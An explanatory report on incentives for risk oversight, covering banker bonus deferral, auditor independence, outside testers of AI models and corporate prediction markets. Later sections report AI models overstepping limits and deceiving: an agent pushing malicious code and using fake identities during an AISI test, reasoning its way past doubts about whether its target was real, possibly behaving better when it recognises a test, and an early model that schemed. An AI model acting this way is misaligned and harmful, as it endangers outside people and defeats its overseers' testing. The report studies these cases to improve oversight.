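Suppose a banker is due a bonus of 100 and has left a hidden problem in the bank's books. Each year there is a 5% chance that the problem surfaces. If it surfaces before the bonus is paid, the bank cancels the whole bonus. The banker discounts future money at 10% a year, so 100 in a year is worth about 91 to them today.

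If the bonus is paid after t years, it is worth 100/1.1ᵗ today to a careful banker with nothing to hide and 100 × 0.95ᵗ/1.1ᵗ to the banker with the hidden problem. The size of the deterrent is the difference between these two values.

| Years deferred | Chance the problem surfaces in time | Value to a careful banker | Value to a banker hiding a problem | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91 | 86 | 5 |
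| 5 | 23% | 62 | 48 | 14 |
| 8 | 34% | 47 | 31 | 16 |
| 15 | 54% | 24 | 11 | 13 |

Lengthening the wait from one year to five roughly triples the deterrent. A banker who could gain 10 today by hiding the problem would hide it under the one-year rule but not under the five-year rule.

But the careful banker has to wait too, and now values the bonus at 62 instead of 91. To make up for this, the bank would have to raise the bonus to 146. That would also raise the deterrent, to 21, but at a 5% discount rate the bank would be paying about 115 in today's money instead of 95. When the deferral exceeds about eight years, the deterrent starts to shrink, because the banker no longer cares much about money so far away.

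The example assumes that the banker knows the true risk. Someone who believes the yearly chance is 1% would feel a five-year deterrent of only 3. Deferral therefore works much better on people who know they are taking a chance than on motivated reasoners.

### Current rules in the UK, the EU and the US

The UK's rules were among the strictest until October 2025. They cover "material risk takers", meaning senior managers and others whose work can seriously affect a bank's risks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the country's main bank supervisor, enforces them under the *Remuneration* section of the PRA Rulebook. A bank should reduce a deferred bonus if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or serious error, if the business does badly, or if its risk management fails. It must be able to claw back a bonus for seven years after awarding it, or ten for a senior manager if an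 investigation is under way. Smaller banks and lower-paid staff are exempt from some of these rules.

The rules also bar bankers from buying insurance against losing a bonus. If a new employer replaces the deferred bonus a banker gave up by changing jobs, the old employer can still have the replacement reduced.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period for bonuses to four years for everyone covered. The minimum had been seven years for some senior managers. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) gives the old period as eight years, probably because senior managers also had to keep their shares for up to a year after receiving them. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. They can also pay the deferred part in yearly instalments from the first year,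 whereas some senior managers previously received nothing until the third year.

Under the old rules, a bank had to defer £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus and could pay it in five instalments between the third and seventh years. It now has to defer only £468,000, in four instalments of £117,000. During the fourth year, the bank can still cancel £117,000, down from £480,000.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, found that they had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. More than a fifth therefore came to light in the fourth year, by which time most of the bonus is now paid, and the other 30% came to light later.

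The supervisor argues that other safeguards make up for this. It expects banks to freeze the bonuses of anyone under investigation, and banks can cut bonuses from other years. The supervisor also hopes that lighter rules will encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, which would leave more money at risk. These are reasonable points, but the supervisor also wanted to make British banks more competitive, and the banks that responded strongly supported the changes.

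| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral | Four years | Four years, or five for top managers of large banks | No binding general rule |
| Share of bonus deferred | 40%, rising to 60% on the part above £660,000 | 40%, or 60% for very large bonuses | No binding general rule |
| Clawback | Seven to ten years | Required, but the directive sets no number of years | Three years, for executives of listed companies whose accounts were wrong |
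| Cap on bonuses | None since October 2023 | Equal to salary, or double with shareholders' approval | None |

In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to write rules on incentive pay at banks. They published proposals in 2011, 2016 and 2024, but none became final, so American banks mainly follow supervisors' guidance. The clawback rule for listed companies applies even if the executive was not at fault, but only when the company has to correct its accounts. An executive who approves a dangerous product can therefore keep the bonus if the profits were reported accurately.

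### Paying the people who check the risks

Under a separate UK rule, the pay of risk, compliance and audit staff must depend on how well they do their own jobs, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". The board's pay committee must directly oversee the pay of the most senior staff in these roles. The EU has the same requirement, and both derive from the 2009 principles.

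The Financial Stability Forum gave two reasons for the rule. Risk staff often help to calculate the profits on which traders' bonuses depend, so they should not gain from inflated figures. Their pay must also be high enough to attract good people and for traders to take them seriously. The index that Ellul and Yerramilli linked to lower risk was also higher for banks with a well-paid chief risk officer.

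The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025) asks banks to consider cutting the bonuses of risk staff whose own failings allowed misconduct, even though these staff are independent of the business. The regulator also expects risk staff to have a say in other people's bonuses, which gives traders a reason to listen to them.

The rule works well for an officer who checks a single trading desk, because the bank can ignore that desk's profits when it sets the officer's bonus. It works less well for the chief risk officer, who checks the whole bank and, like other senior risk takers, must normally receive at least half of any bonus in shares or similar securities. The chief risk officer's wealth therefore still rises with the bank's profits. The same is true of an AI developer's safety team if its members own shares in the company.

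There seems to be little direct evidence on whether this rule changes what risk staff decide. Moore and colleagues' study of agents paid a flat fee suggests that the rule removes only part of the bias.

### Shareholders can undo a pay rule

The case for deferral assumes that bankers take risks their employers do not want. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) instead presents a mathematical model in which shareholders want too much risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank if it fails. They design bonuses to encourage that risk. If a regulator forces them to defer the bonuses, they can change other terms of pay, such as the size of the bonus or the salary.

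In the model, the rule's effect depends on whether it makes careful work more or less expensive for shareholders to reward than careless work. Shareholders can encourage more care by paying the bonus later, so that it depends on the bank surviving longer, or by offering a larger bonus.

When rival employers compete hard for a banker, their offers largely determine the total value of the pay package, so shareholders who want the banker to take more care have to pay the bonus later. A moderate deferral rule adds no cost for shareholders who already wanted careful work, because they would have deferred the bonus anyway. It reduces risk by making careless work more expensive for shareholders.

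A very long deferral reduces care. Shareholders must offer a bigger bonus to get more careful work, and a bigger bonus costs more to defer, so beyond some point they save money by accepting less care. Hoffmann and colleagues find that strict enough deferral rules always have this effect. Adding a clawback does not help unless it also covers salary, because shareholders can otherwise turn part of the bonus into salary.

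They conclude that regulators should first require banks to hold more capital, which puts more of shareholders' own money at risk, and should use deferral only as a supplement. Their model uses no data on actual banks, and it assumes that shareholders control pay closely, which is doubtful at a company with a powerful chief executive. But Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) studied staff pay at six large UK banks and found some evidence that deferral rules raised total pay, as the worked example would suggest. They also found that the cap on bonuses, which the UK then shared with the EU, moved pay from bonuses into salaries without reducing the total.

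Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2015), in *Bonus caps, deferrals and bankers' risk-taking*, simulated the effects of these rules on a banker who has to bear some cost to make the bank safer. If the banker was indifferent to risk, deferring bonuses made no difference, while capping them at the banker's salary reduced risk by 13% on average. Deferral did reduce risk if the banker disliked it, as long as the cost of making the bank safer was not too high.

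The result for caps did not hold in a later article, *Bonus caps and bankers’ risk-taking*, in which Jokivuolle and colleagues let the bank respond to the cap. They found that the bank would make the remaining bonus more sensitive to profits, so the cap had a negligible effect on the median large US bank. Only a few banks with extremely high bonuses became much safer.

After the UK removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023, bonuses rose relative to salaries. *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) suggests that this may not have much effect on the risk of extreme losses while other banking rules remain strict, but that it can still encourage managers to take risks that rise and fall with the whole market.

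### Executives who lost fortunes

Having wealth at stake may not be enough to make people careful. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse. The chief executives did not sell shares ahead of the crisis and lost enormous sums.

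Other economists still think that pay encouraged reckless decisions, a view that Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis". Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann pointed out that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. These executives lost a great deal when the two investment banks collapsed in 2008, but they had already become very rich.

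Both accounts can be true. Executives may have been less careful because they had already cashed out a fortune, but if they had expected a crash, they would have sold their remaining shares too. They kept those shares, which suggests that they misjudged the risk. Shares are also a poor test of deferral because they reward executives for taking risks that shareholders like, even if depositors and taxpayers do not.

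Most of the evidence on clawbacks comes from ordinary companies and concerns their accounts. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market, had to correct their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. In a second paper, in 2015, the researchers found that managers manipulated accounting estimates less but did more to change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Clawbacks seem to discourage the behaviour that triggers them, but managers under the same pressure may then find another way to meet their targets.

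Clawbacks are also fairly rare. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Implementing the FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices and their Implementation Standards* (2019), banks most often reduce the current year's bonus instead. They had used malus more since the crisis, but clawback less, and many countries reported legal obstacles to clawback. Supervisors in six jurisdictions did not routinely collect figures on malus. Bankers are unlikely to fear clawback if they have never seen it used, although the threat alone might deter some people.

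### Safety staff who own shares in an AI developer

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, which can be worth a great deal. Suppose a head of safety owns $5 million of shares and is deciding whether to block a release. If blocking it would reduce the company's value by 2%, the head of safety would lose $100,000, and a chief executive who owns $1 billion of shares would lose $20 million.

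The closest thing to a pay rule for risk staff at AI developers is in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Under the code, developers should promote a healthy attitude to risk, for example by giving the staff who assess severe risks enough independence and the right incentives to judge them without bias. The code sets no deferral period and has no rule on whether those staff may own shares.

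OpenAI's best-known pay rule discouraged safety warnings. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the condition. The condition was in effect a clawback that speaking out could trigger, and it weakened the last of the five features of independence, which is what an assessor may publish.

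British bank rules offer a better model. When a banker moves to a senior public post in financial policy or regulation, the Prudential Regulation Authority may let the old employer exchange the banker's deferred shares for other securities or, in wholly exceptional cases, a claim to cash. The deferral, malus and clawback terms stay the same. An AI developer could make the same exchange for its senior safety staff, who would lose nothing by blocking a release unless the company went bankrupt. They would also gain nothing if the share price rose sharply, so the company would have to pay them more to keep them. Another option is to give the release decision to people who own no shares in the company. Anthropic already has people without shares choose some of its directors, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

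Deferral might suit AI developers in one respect, because they compete intensely for staff, and Hoffmann and colleagues expect moderate deferral to work under such competition. But a rival can replace whatever pay a departing researcher forfeits, and AI developers have no equivalent of the UK rule that lets the old employer reduce the replacement. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which also defers pay in effect, but companies often arrange sales for their staff. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares.

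Nobody knows how long AI developers should defer pay. The UK chose four years for banks partly because it had records of how long they took to discover their mistakes. No such records exist for severe harm from AI, and the time it takes to discover such harm may change with each generation of models.

Pay rules cannot cover the most serious harms. A company has to still exist to cancel a bonus, and it needs a court to enforce a clawback. If an AI system caused a catastrophe on the scale that some developers say is possible, there might be nobody left to do either. The people who approved the release would suffer too, but in the worked example the deterrent depended on the risk they believed they were taking. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible will not be deterred by how bad it would be.

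Pay rules can still apply to failures discovered before they cause harm. British regulators expect banks to consider cutting bonuses after a serious failure of risk management, even if the bank lost nothing. An AI developer could likewise cancel the deferred pay of an executive who withheld a worrying test result or released a model before the required tests were finished. The developer would need someone to discover the failure and a board willing to penalise an executive whose risky decision had turned out well.

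## Inspectors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect

Companies can cancel bonuses only for failures that somebody discovers, and many hire outsiders to look for them. In an outside review, people who do not work for the company examine its risk assessment. These reviewers are not always independent, because the company often chooses them, pays them and can replace them the following year. Economists have measured the effects of this arrangement, in one case with a randomised trial.

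### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, decided that government inspections were failing to control pollution. It ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Many of these plants hire and pay a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's water and air. The auditors send a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

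When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began the research for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them that the audits were unreliable, despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

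The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants in the ordinary system and randomly chose the other 233 for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
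- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors that they might. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they probably looked more believable than very low ones. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

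About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues think this happened because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The benefit therefore depended on the regulator's power to punish plants, which the auditors did not have.

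Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more truthfully on plants assigned to it at random than on plants that had hired it, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked

Random assignment of plants shows that the reform as a whole caused the change, but not which of its four parts did, because every plant in the reformed group received all four. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but not from a randomised comparison.

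They argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors could still attract clients by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. A company that copied only the flat fee might therefore gain little.

The trial is better evidence about dishonesty than about motivated reasoning. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, whereas the agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues seem to have believed their biased valuations. Random assignment might reduce both problems, since auditors have less reason to identify with a plant that did not choose them, but the trial did not test this.

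Back-checks also need something that two teams can measure separately, such as the emissions from a chimney. Nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, but back-checks could still be useful for the parts of a safety assessment that give repeatable results, such as how often a model's safeguards fail against a fixed set of attacks.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

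Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because the expected fee was larger or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

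Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a change in the economy is unlikely to explain the result. But the higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, because a contract with the issuer should also give the agency more private information, as Bonsall (2014) points out in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*. The rise among bonds with larger fees is better explained by bias, although large issuers may also have had more good news to share. Later defaults test for bias more directly, since bonds with inflated ratings should default more often than other bonds with the same rating.

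Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that also suggest bias. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities backed by bundles of debt. The team that monitored these ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. Both teams worked for the same agency, so a company may be able to improve a risk assessment by keeping the assessors away from customers, even if it cannot make them fully independent.

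Reform has been rare. In 2002 three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they did not know of any enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

### Who tests AI models

Frontier AI developers test their own models and invite outsiders to test them further. The best-known outside testers are small and specialised. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks and whether they could speed up AI research or escape human control. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that models deceive their users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and tests for many kinds of danger, including whether models can help with cyberattacks. Its American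 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own its shares, but other ties can matter too. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture therefore earns money from Claude while evaluating Anthropic. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, for much the same reason.

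METR relies on donations and has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models. British taxpayers fund AISI. The table compares these two testers with the auditors in Gujarat on the five features of independence.

| | Ordinary Gujarat auditor | Gujarat auditor after the reform | METR at Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
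| Who appoints them | The plant | Random draw | Anthropic | The government, but the developer has to grant access |
| Who pays them | The plant | Central pool | Donors | Taxpayers |
| What they may see | The plant, on dates arranged in advance | The same | Internal tools and unpublished data | Some models before release, with safeguards switched off |
| What they may stop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
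| What they may publish | A report to the plant and the regulator | The same | Their findings, after Anthropic's redactions | Their findings, including unfavourable ones |

METR and AISI do not need a developer's money, but they need its permission to test its models. Apart from audits that a few new laws will require, developers give outsiders access voluntarily. A tester without access to the newest models cannot do its main work, so the threat of losing access may influence METR much as the threat of losing a client influences an auditor. There is no public evidence that this threat has made METR's findings less critical, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

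Access has improved a great deal. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. By October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment, workspace, and access to many of the same internal tools its staff use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. AISI can switch off a model's safeguards to see what it is capable of, and it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release.

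However, evaluators who share an office with an Anthropic safety team may come to see problems as the team does, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The Navy's site representatives also work in the plants they watch, but they report to headquarters and the plant cannot remove them.

### What outside testers may publish

Developers have reason to keep some information secret because it could help criminals or competitors, but they can give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this requirement and said the requirement had not applied to its other published reports.

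METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know roughly how much was removed.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A reviewer that only wanted to please its host would not have published this disagreement, although it concerned only a warning level and not the main question of catastrophic risk.

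A few weeks later, the chair of a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, and the company refused to give the committee the unredacted version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

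METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. The result is alarming, but it also makes the company's technology look impressive, so its publication is weak evidence that Anthropic would be as open about a finding that could only harm its business.

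A clinical trial's monitoring committee also works with secret data, but the FDA can examine the data when the company applies to sell the drug. METR's readers have to trust METR unless a government gains the power to examine the information METR saw.

### Two assessments of one incident

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following week, disclosed that in ten of these runs an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

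AISI also made mistakes. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their safeguards. Some runs had faulty instructions, and nobody had set up monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI had earlier judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and it admitted that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. This is the kind of error about risk that outside testers are supposed to catch.

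AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI would look better if the model was mainly at fault, and Anthropic if the test was. Neither organisation simply took the side that suited it. AISI had already published its mistakes, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

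The two analyses agree on much of what went wrong. For AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that its target was part of the exercise. The clearly invalid reasons all supported that conclusion, which would have allowed the model to carry on with its task. AISI's researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. Anthropic had already used the same term in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), where it also cited a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task as part of the problem.

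Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stresses that AISI had turned off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as one it had disclosed in September, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The company thought Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

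The main disagreement is about why Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot tell, because the newer models also recognised more often that they were being tested. The plants in Gujarat knew the date of an audit in advance, so they could cause a similar problem by running their pollution controls that day.

AISI's own figures give some idea of how strong this objection is. In a set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Suppose that training had changed only the model's ability to recognise a test, and that it never attacked when it recognised one. Mythos 5.1 would then have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs. That is possible, because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its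 written reasoning. But unless Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in almost every run, something else must have improved as well.

Anthropic holds the evidence that could best settle the question, and it also has the most to gain from the favourable explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that they lack information about how the company trained its models, so they could not check whether a change in training explains the improvement. AISI had good access to the models' reasoning but almost none to the training that produced it.

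The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if AISI and Anthropic had worked separately, because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. METR has relevant experience from investigating a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it also depends on access to Anthropic. Its review would be more informative if it reached its conclusions before discussing them with AISI or Anthropic.

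### Whether outside findings change releases

In the clearest case of an outside warning before a release, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice that May in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. The company said it had changed the model's training partly because of such findings.

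The version Anthropic released was therefore different from the one Apollo had warned about. However, Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour in its own tests and might have made the changes anyway. It also released the final version without having Apollo repeat the full assessment, relying on its own tests to conclude that the problem was largely fixed. In the drug trials, by contrast, the committee that raised a concern usually also saw the later data.

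Developers have also fixed specific faults. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Findings like this are useful, but responding to them tests a company's judgment only mildly, because a quick repair takes few resources and does not threaten the launch.

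A worrying result with no quick fix is a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in tests AISI ran before the public release, OpenAI's new model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors had. In the scenarios that AISI also used for Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model, and there is no public sign that the finding delayed it.

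There were reasons not to treat the finding as decisive. AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to block such attacks. In 89% of runs, the model's reasoning also included a statement that the test's results were fabricated, so the model may behave differently on the real internet. Only records of OpenAI's discussions before the release could show whether it weighed these points carefully or accepted them because they were convenient.

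Outside findings have had a clearer effect on what a developer says about risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model as "low", up from "very low". A misaligned model is one that does not reliably act as its developer intends. The company said recent disclosures about models' conduct in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own in July, so AISI's report was probably only part of the reason. The company released the model with the higher estimate.

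Timing limits what outside reviewers can change. METR published its disagreement about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, more than two months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. A review published after the next model is on sale can improve later assessments, but it cannot stop the release it examines. The monitoring committee for torcetrapib reported to Pfizer before the drug went on sale because the company had to finish the trial before applying to sell it.

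After the July incident, AISI paused its own riskiest cybersecurity tests. At the start of October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during the pause and described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released. AISI could still test models in full simulations, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but its highest-risk cyber tests were on hold when that model came out.

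## Prediction markets at Google and Ford

Outside testers such as METR see what a developer shows them, but many of the developer's employees already know which tests went badly and which deadlines are unrealistic. They may keep quiet if colleagues have suffered for bringing bad news. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, gives employees a reason to reveal what they know. Managers can read the price of a contract as the probability of the event.

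In 2005 Bo Cowgill and a few other Google employees set up an internal prediction market. Cowgill (2005) wrote in *Putting crowd wisdom to work* that it would forecast launch dates, new office openings and other matters of strategic importance. Ford and many other companies have also run prediction markets, most of them only briefly.

### How trades become a probability

Suppose a contract pays 1 unit of play money if a product launches by the end of June, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the launch has a 70% chance expects the contract to pay 0.70 on average, so they expect to gain by buying below that price and selling above it. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until nobody expects to profit from further trading.

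Google used a continuous double auction, as stock exchanges do, in which a trade happens when one employee's offer to buy matches another's offer to sell. If few people are trading, an employee may have nobody to trade with. Ford and a third company used software that always offers to buy or sell, following a logarithmic scoring rule designed by the economist Robin Hanson.

Under this rule, the software counts the "yes" shares (y) and "no" shares (n) traders hold. A purchase costs the amount by which it raises b × ln(exp(y/b) + exp(n/b)), where b is a number called the liquidity. The price of a "yes" share is exp(y/b) / (exp(y/b) + exp(n/b)).

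With a liquidity of 100 and no shares sold, the price is 50%. A trader who buys 100 "yes" shares pays 100 × ln(e + 1) − 100 × ln 2, or about 62, and moves the price to about 73%. The shares pay 100 if the event happens, so the trader either makes 38 or loses 62. A second purchase of 100 shares would cost about 81 and move the price to 88%, so someone who believes the chance is 73% should stop after the first.

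A higher liquidity setting makes the price harder to move. At 1,000, buying the same 100 shares would move the price only from 50% to 52.5%. A company with few traders therefore needs a fairly low setting, or the price will stay near its starting value.

### How accurate the markets were

In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate they call Firm X. Their 2013 draft with the same title describes the three systems in detail.

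| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Demand for products, deadlines, quality, outside news, and questions just for fun | Weekly car sales and the appeal of possible new features | Commodity prices, the economy and politics |
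| Design | Double auction | Logarithmic scoring rule | Almost all logarithmic scoring rule with yes/no contracts |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Prices at Google and Firm X were roughly calibrated, meaning events priced at 30% happened about 30% of the time. Ford's sales markets also did well, but its feature markets did badly because employees overestimated how much focus groups would like features with only lukewarm support inside the company.

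Ford provides the best comparison with experts because it employed people to forecast weekly sales and took their forecasts seriously when planning production. Across 78 forecasts covering six models over 13 weeks, the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts'. Squaring exaggerates the gap, and a typical error was only about 13% smaller. The p-value was 0.104, so if the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The experts also seem to have known things that the price did not reflect, because the best combination of the two forecasts gave weight to both.

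The markets at Google and Firm X also beat insiders, with errors 27% lower at Google and 8% to 9% lower at Firm X. These results were statistically much clearer than Ford's. But the insiders had only chosen the ranges or thresholds for the questions, and may have put less effort into that than Ford's experts put into a sales forecast.

Cowgill helped create the Google market that he evaluated. There is no sign that this affected the results, and the paper reports many flaws in the market. But Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland argue in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) that academics who study these markets generally have reason to make them look promising. They also point out that companies now have better forecasting tools than those the early markets beat.

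### Optimism at Google

An earlier paper on the same Google data, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found a large bias towards good news. On questions with two possible answers, one of them better for Google, the better answer traded at 46% on average but came true only about 20% of the time, with every trade weighted equally. The bias was concentrated in matters that employees controlled, such as whether they would finish a project on time, and did not appear in their bets on outside news.

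Some of this bias may have been deliberate, since a team can make itself look good by betting on its own project. Team members and their friends did bet more optimistically than other people. But the bias also grew by about four percentage points on the day after Google's shares rose 2%, and the increase soon faded. Someone who was only trying to impress a manager would have no reason to bet more optimistically after a good day on the stock market. The good news seems more likely to have made people hopeful, so that they believed what they were betting.

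New employees were more optimistic than experienced ones. Google advised staff to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and newcomers may have mistaken these ambitious targets for forecasts.

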